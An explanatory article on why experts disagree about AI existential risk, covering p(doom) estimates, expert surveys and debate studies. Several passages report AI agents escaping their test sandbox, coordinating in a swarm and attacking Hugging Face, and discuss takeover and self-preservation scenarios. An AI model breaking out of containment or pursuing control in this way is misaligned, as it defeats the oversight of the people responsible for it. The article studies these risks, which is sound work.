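# Why experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and how far human judgement of AI can be trusted

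## What experts are judging, and how far apart they are

Experts in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some think this is almost certain within a century, some think it is less likely than a fatal asteroid strike, and many hold views in between. People were worried before the technology existed. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

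The question became a public dispute in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. That May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press article on the renewed dispute in September 2026. The statement contains no probability, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 90% could both sign it. Three years later, Veiga found no consensus on how likely such a catastrophe is and no widely accepted estimate of how soon it might happen. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts advised on, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control over AI "unusually ambiguous".

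### Three kinds of judgement

People who call AI dangerous or harmless may be making a claim about what a current system can do, what it tends to do, or what later systems will do and cause. Some of these claims take much longer to check than others.

Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it well. A tester can check a claim about capability in hours or weeks by giving the system the task. Success settles the matter, but failure is weaker evidence because a better set-up might have produced a success. Testers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. A related measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually half. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found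 a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic also says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up the building of AI, and that the direct evidence is held inside the companies. Outsiders therefore have to rely on second-hand evidence about this speed-up, which is one of the most disputed quantities in the debate.

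Propensity is what an AI system tends to do when it has a choice. Identifying a tendency takes many runs in varied situations, because one transcript shows only that a system did something once. A system that can tell a test from real use may also act differently in each. Checking can take months, and some of the evidence turns up late. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had targeted a public repository of software packages in May, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

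Forecasts about later systems take years or decades to check, and no one would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, we still won't have learned much about whether the risk was closer to 1% or 20%, because survival was the likely outcome under both estimates.

One incident shows the difference between a capability, a propensity and a forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had found an unknown flaw in the software that isolated them, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Franzen reports that METR later found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The capability to break out and coordinate is therefore established.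 Whether agents would do so in ordinary use is a question of propensity, which is harder to answer because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Any claim about what a stronger swarm would do next year is a forecast. People who accept all of METR's findings can still disagree about the propensity and the forecast.

### Who does the judging

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, but most of them do not study catastrophes. Safety researchers study how AI might fail or escape control, though many chose that work because they were already worried. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal data, but they also have products to sell. Economists know how earlier technologies spread through firms and jobs. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Studies often compare them with domain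 experts, who here are usually people chosen for their knowledge of machine learning, AI safety or AI policy.

Each side is quick to suspect the other's motives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). LeCun has his own AI company. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang dismisses the extinction warning as nonsense. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. The executives who warn loudest also sell AI. Because people on both sides have financial interests, those interests are a poor guide to who is right.

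### The spread of the numbers

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The table below gives figures from people with some standing in the field, and its third column matters as much as its second.

| Who | Figure | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher, University of Louisville | 99.9% | Human extinction within a century | October 2026 |
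| Geoffrey Irving, safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | Catastrophe, if someone builds superintelligence | October 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, safety researcher | about 50% | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI | April 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | September 2025 |
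| Yoshua Bengio, deep-learning pioneer | about 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | July 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe, all things considered | June 2024 |
| Jacob Coxon, safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic | 10% | Human extinction within a decade | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | April 2024 |

The experts at the two extremes have barely changed their views. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) reported Yampolskiy's figure on 2 October, and VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, a June interview, has the same number in its full title. LeCun offered no new percentage in his October 2026 interview, but told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (In the interview, the headline's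 "zero concerns" refers to the recent incidents with AI agents.) Others have changed their views a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a figure above 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years before.

The highest and lowest estimates in the table are further apart than their percentages suggest. In odds, Yampolskiy's estimate is 999 to 1 in favour of extinction and LeCun's is at least 9,999 to 1 against, a ratio of about ten million. If both were answering the same question, someone who agreed with LeCun would need evidence ten million times more likely if extinction is coming than if it is not to reach Yampolskiy's estimate.

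Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. Suppose an incident is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it is not. Someone who started at 50% should move to 91%, while someone who started at 0.01% should move to about 0.1% and can reasonably remain unworried.

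But part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Christiano's 50% covers any irreversible wrecking of the future, and he put extinction alone at about 20%. Irving's 50% applies only if someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A person who accepts that figure but thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will build it this century should report 10%. Different time frames also distort the comparison. Coxon's 10% looks low beside the others, but a constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century.

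Hinton has given two estimates of the risk from AI, and either could be quoted as his. He gave 10–20% as his considered view and more than 50% as his independent impression, which is the number he reaches before allowing for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

Famous experts are not a representative sample of the field. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a century.

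### The positions in autumn 2026

Below, "the concerned" are experts who think an existential catastrophe from AI this century has a substantial probability, and "the sceptical" are those who think the probability is very small. Their public positions depend on more than this estimate.

The most prominent statement of the concerned position is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). Amodei argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that work on safety can keep up. He gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, he points to the Hugging Face attack, which he attributes to a "fanatically devoted collective". The attack did little harm, but he thinks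 a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within six months to a year such a swarm might seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

That last warning usefully comes with a deadline, which falls between March and September 2027. But it is about what a swarm could do, so the absence of such damage by then would not refute it. The damage it warns of is also in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far short of extinction.

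Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down AI development. A pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn plenty from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in a January essay he complained of "doomerism" whose language resembled religion or science fiction, but insisted that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

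Under Amodei's plan, companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic has committed only to the first step, which Franzen notes does not slow the company's own training runs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators the same access. Coxon, who had resigned days earlier, says both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon and Amodei both think the danger is serious and near, but they disagree about whether a company can responsibly keep building in the meantime.

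Sceptics think AI is a powerful technology that people can control and that will spread gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this view under the name "AI as normal technology". LeCun takes a similar view of the summer's incidents. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the enclosures meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers the incidents "totally preventable" and thinks the remedy is better engineering and oversight.

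Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a different reason for doubt in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). He argues that chips and good data are scarce, and he sees no plausible way for a model to improve itself beyond human control without them. "I haven't yet seen a compelling argument of how it could materially happen," he said of an existential catastrophe. His doubt is about AI escaping human control, and he still takes seriously the chance that a malicious person could use AI to make a biological weapon.

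Das's argument and Amodei's essay differ on whether AI systems can greatly speed up AI research without a matching increase in chips and data. This question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Das would lose his main reason for calm if AI systems can do this, and Amodei would lose one of his two reasons for urgency if they can't. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT who thinks the danger has some credibility, told ABC News that there is "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the feedback loop is feasible.

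Another group mainly wants the harms that AI already does to get at least as much attention as extinction. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described people alarmed by the practical problems that chatbots and deepfake videos were creating at the time, as distinct from people worried about the far future. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation that runs the private messaging service Signal, was among the best-known critics of this kind. Das similarly complained in 2026 that existential risk gets media hype out of proportion to its likelihood. But even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could think that fraud, bias and surveillance deserve more effort, because they are happening now and people know how to reduce them.

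A tiny p(doom) doesn't determine which policy someone supports, either. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has put the chance of doom at zero, wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and warned that regulation could create a cartel of government-approved companies. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) placed him in opposition to both Whittaker and the people trying to prevent doomsday, and counted at least three extremes in a debate that others had described as two-sided.

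All these people can read the same test results and incident reports, except those that companies keep private. Why do they still disagree so much about the danger? And how reliable is their judgement, both of existing systems and of those nobody has built yet?

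## What surveys of experts show

Famous people give their p(doom) figures in response to different questions, so it is hard to tell how much they really disagree. In a survey, hundreds of experts can be asked the same question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts every month, and began with 339 from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists behind "AI as normal technology", co-wrote the panel's founding paper, so the project is not solely the work of people worried about AI's dangers.

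### What the panel predicts

In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about catastrophe, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. That is over 800 million people, but still far short of extinction. Panellists gave one probability for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is merely a capable assistant. They gave another for a world where progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

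| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid world, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, but it is hard to know how far to trust a ratio that involves a probability as small as 0.08%.

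The overall probability of catastrophe also depends on how likely each kind of progress is, so neither row gives it alone. In February 2026 the panel's experts gave median probabilities of 20% for rapid progress, 50% for moderate progress and 24% for slow progress (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). These weights would imply about a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if moderate progress were as safe as slow progress, and about 8% if it were as dangerous as rapid progress. These estimates are rough, because medians from different questions do not combine the way one person's probabilities do.

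A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. The mean of the same 1,321 answers was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

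LEAP's panellists also explained their forecasts in writing. They disagreed, among other things, about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to take protective measures.

Most of the panel think those smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about AI catastrophe, so they seem to doubt very large disasters rather than harm from AI in general.

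The panel has also come to expect more from AI. In the summer of 2025, its members predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave nine months later. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. However, 74% of these respondents stayed within one level of their first answer.

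People can expect AI to have a large impact without expecting a bad one. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. Someone who holds that view can still put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent.

### Whether experts disagree about progress or about its effects

Das and Amodei disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development. If most experts are divided over the same question, seeing how fast AI progresses over the next few years should reduce their disagreement. If most experts instead disagree about what very capable AI would do to the world, watching its capabilities grow will resolve much less of the disagreement.

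Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement over economic forecasts was "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by surveying 69 economists and 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, along with superforecasters and the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person predicted economic growth and several other outcomes, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They also gave a probability for each of the three scenarios. For some outcomes they gave a range, so the researchers could estimate how unsure each person was.

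To check, Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of values is, as the average squared distance from the mean. The law states that if the values fall into groups, the total variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' averages:

Var(Y) = E( Var(Y | X) ) + Var( E(Y | X) )

Here Y is the outcome, X is the group, E is an average and the vertical bar means "given". Now let Y be growth in 2030, let I be a forecaster drawn at random, and let R be the scenario, which is either rapid progress or slow-to-moderate progress. Applying the law repeatedly splits the spread of all the forecasts into four parts:

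Var(Y) = E( Var(Y | R, I) ) + E( Var( E(Y | R, I) | R ) ) + E( Var( E(Y | R) | I ) ) + Var( E( E(Y | R) | I ) )

In order, these are each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, disagreement between forecasters about that growth, each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement between forecasters about how likely each scenario is.

In the paper's invented example, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Each is also slightly unsure about growth within each scenario. Pooling the two forecasts gives average growth of 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it. A counts for more in the first average because A thinks rapid progress is more likely. To isolate disagreement about progress, the method replaces both forecasters'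 growth estimates with these averages but keeps each forecaster's own probability of rapid progress. A then expects growth of about 4.4% and B about 2.8%, and the variance between those two numbers is the fourth part.

| Source of the spread | Invented example | Economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
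| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% |

Unlike A and B in the example, who disagree mainly about progress, the real economists disagree almost entirely about its effects. Those effects account for 16.1 of the 16.4 percentage points that come from disagreement, or about 98%. But most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The industry and policy group showed the same pattern, most strongly for the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, where disagreement about effects made up 61.7% of the variance and disagreement about progress made up 0.7%.

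The method behind this result has two weaknesses. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may be imagining different machines, and the method counts that as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because the written explanations showed people departing from the scenarios in similar ways. The method also merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so the economists' considerable disagreement about which of those was more likely is counted as disagreement about effects too. This probably doesn't change the answer, since the median economist's growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 percentage points apart.

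The decomposition covers only the economy, but LEAP's risk figures suggest a similar conclusion about catastrophe. Suppose everyone agreed with the median expert that the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Then even someone certain of slow progress and someone certain of rapid progress would differ by only a factor of about five in odds. LeCun and Yampolskiy differ by a factor of about ten million. Disagreement about progress up to 2030 therefore explains very little of that gap, and most of the rest must come from different views of what capable AI would do, or of how far it will advance after 2030. Views about progress after 2030 matter because many of those who are concerned expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario.

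### Tools and agents

Experts who disagree about the effects of powerful AI may be picturing different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and their familiarity with some ideas from machine learning and AI safety.

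The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the other view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

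These are clusters of opinions, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the risk is real but smaller than is often claimed.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which does not match the detailed results.) People more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that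 catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. But people already worried about AI are more likely to read about safety and to take jobs in it, so familiarity with the literature would correlate with concern even if reading it changed nobody's mind.

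The published numbers allow a rough test of whether self-selection into safety work explains the link. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. The familiar group was about 26 people, so roughly four of them agreed. Safety researchers were 9% of the sample, and the average scores Field gives for them are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Their average on the off-switch statement was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were in the familiar group, removing them leaves about 19 people, of whom four, or 21%, agreed. The gap then shrinks from 26 points to 20, which could be chance with so few people. On that assumption, self-selection explains some of the link, but the sample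 is too small to show whether it explains the rest.

The survey also included an experiment, which in principle gives better evidence about causes. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. People also learn much less from a few minutes of reading than from studying a subject.

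The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about the engineering side of machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same kind of evidence to argue that people fear AI because they do not know how it works. This is another reason to be careful with the unfamiliarity explanation.

### What the wording does

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that their answers depended strongly on phrasing. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. It asked others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

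The survey's questions on extinction had a similar problem. The 5% median came from a question about "future AI advances" in general. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the narrower question should have received the lower number. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the danger easier to imagine. The twofold difference matters a great deal for anyone who quotes the 5%, though individual experts differ from each other by far more.

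Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* in 2024 that many of the survey's questions reflected the perspective of people worried about existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which he pointed out not every researcher accepts. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Dietterich's objection is a good reason not to quote answers to the questions with that assumption as overall probabilities. It does not apply to the 5% figure, because that question did not include the assumption.

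A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers used an open question, which avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. But the number who mention a danger doesn't show how likely researchers think it is, because open questions measure what people think of first. A researcher who would give extinction a 5% chance if asked might never mention it.

Survey answers can also be misreported. The original version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, which is different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23% but see no chance of a majority choosing it. Someone who sees a 46% chance that half the panel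 will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to, would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its post and its report after readers discussed the error.

Surveys also set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if the world carries on as usual, and five of them more than a 10% chance even with pragmatic safety measures. These figures aren't directly comparable with LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030, because the Delphi study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, while LEAP's threshold is over 800 times as many deaths. The Delphi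 study's full scale, in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, also includes harms that need not kill anyone, such as a total surveillance state.

| Survey | The bad outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller harm | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | By the end of 2050 | Median expert 62% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
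| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years, directly because of AI | By 2100 | Median expert 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5% |
| Field | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI", with no threshold | No deadline | 43% agree that these are overstated |

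A loss of $100 billion with no deaths would count in the first two rows but not in the next two. A permanent AI takeover that killed few people would count in the AI Impacts survey but not as a catastrophe in LEAP. So the same person could truthfully give very different answers to these surveys.

### Occupation, interest and selection

Explanations of experts' views by their jobs, their employers or the company they keep differ in how much data they have behind them.

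Occupation predicts opinion, at least for safety researchers. On Field's five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing machine-learning methods can produce AI better at science than the best human scientists (3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry), so the disagreement is partly about AI progress. But there were perhaps seven safety researchers, and most came through the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Outside safety research, occupation seems to matter much less. Academics and industry staff gave similar answers to most of Field's questions, and Karger and colleagues found less disagreement between economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public than within each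 group.

There is less evidence on how employers' interests affect people's views. In July 2026, 1,171 staff at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. This is some evidence that people don't play down the danger to protect their employers, because if they did, staff at these companies should be among the least worried.

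A suspicious reader could reply that such warnings advertise how powerful the companies' products are, or that a worldwide agreement would hurt each company less than slowing down alone. But if self-interest can explain both reassurance and alarm, neither is evidence of it. Because the signatories chose to sign, their number also does not show what a typical employee believes. Support for slowing down extends beyond these companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A better test of whether employers' interests shape people's views would compare people who do similar work for companies, universities and governments, and follow those who move between them.

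Selection is the explanation with the most data behind it, though mainly for why surveys disagree with each other. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who attends such events. The audience also chose from ranges instead of writing a number, the question had an extra word in brackets ("unimpeded"), and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. These differences are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

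The expert surveys have milder versions of this problem. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those who did not. Giving extra weight to under-represented groups changed the results very little, but the researchers could adjust only for what they knew about the people who didn't take part, such as where they worked, and not for their views on AI.

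It is harder to establish whether selection also explains the experts' own beliefs. Researchers would have to survey machine-learning students about the danger before they choose a specialism, and again several years later. LEAP follows the same people over time, but it recruited them when they were already established in their fields.

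## What happens when the two sides debate

Surveys show what experts believe, but not whether they would change their minds after a long argument with someone who disagrees. If sceptical and concerned people differ mainly because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, debate should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023.

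### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, faced 172 questions on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which participants worked alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally with access to another team's reasoning. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

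The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 project, gives these figures and reports that neither group persuaded the other much. The groups were often closer on near-term questions. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

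Some readers thought the participants had not argued enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had barely heard the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that some of the AI experts might be people who "make robot arms or something". One participant recalled that discussion within teams had dwindled.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find what would settle the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the team expected them to give figures above 10%. The team began its search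 for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition required either human extinction or at least a million years with a human population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not necessarily count.

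In April and May 2023 the participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls. In the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk and question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

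| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one person can move it, and the individual forecasts show that this happened in both groups. The concerned group's median fell because one participant went from 25% to 20%, reasoning that relevant people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. The sceptics' median rose because one person went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

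Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to government and public reactions to AI, which were shifting quickly in the weeks after GPT-4's release. Another went from 65% to 55% because they now gave more weight to the possibility of AI taking over without killing everyone. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error.

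The gap between the two groups is also smaller than their medians suggest. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, while the sceptics' own estimates differed by up to a factor of 20,000. One sceptic at the bottom of that range admitted to "endlessly arguing with myself" about how many zeros to write.

### Whether they understood each other

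Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer term, or they had different views of the world beyond AI.

To check whether the two groups understood each other, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. Concerned participants gave much the same list when stating the sceptics' case. The sceptics could also explain that the concerned participants were worried because AI was progressing fast, developers had incentives to be incautious, and nobody knew how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

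These sceptics' low estimates are therefore unlikely to come from not knowing the safety literature. Field's survey raised that possibility about people who doubt the danger, but these 11 people spent weeks on the literature and their median estimate barely moved. The project is a weaker test of the opposite suspicion, that the concerned have not properly heard the sceptical case, because they spent less than half as long on it as the sceptics did and had less assigned reading.

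Being able to list an argument is also weak evidence of understanding it, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the study had 22 participants and no comparison group.

### How to measure a crux

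If the sides disagree because they expect different things to happen by 2030, finding out what does happen by then should bring their views closer. The researchers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

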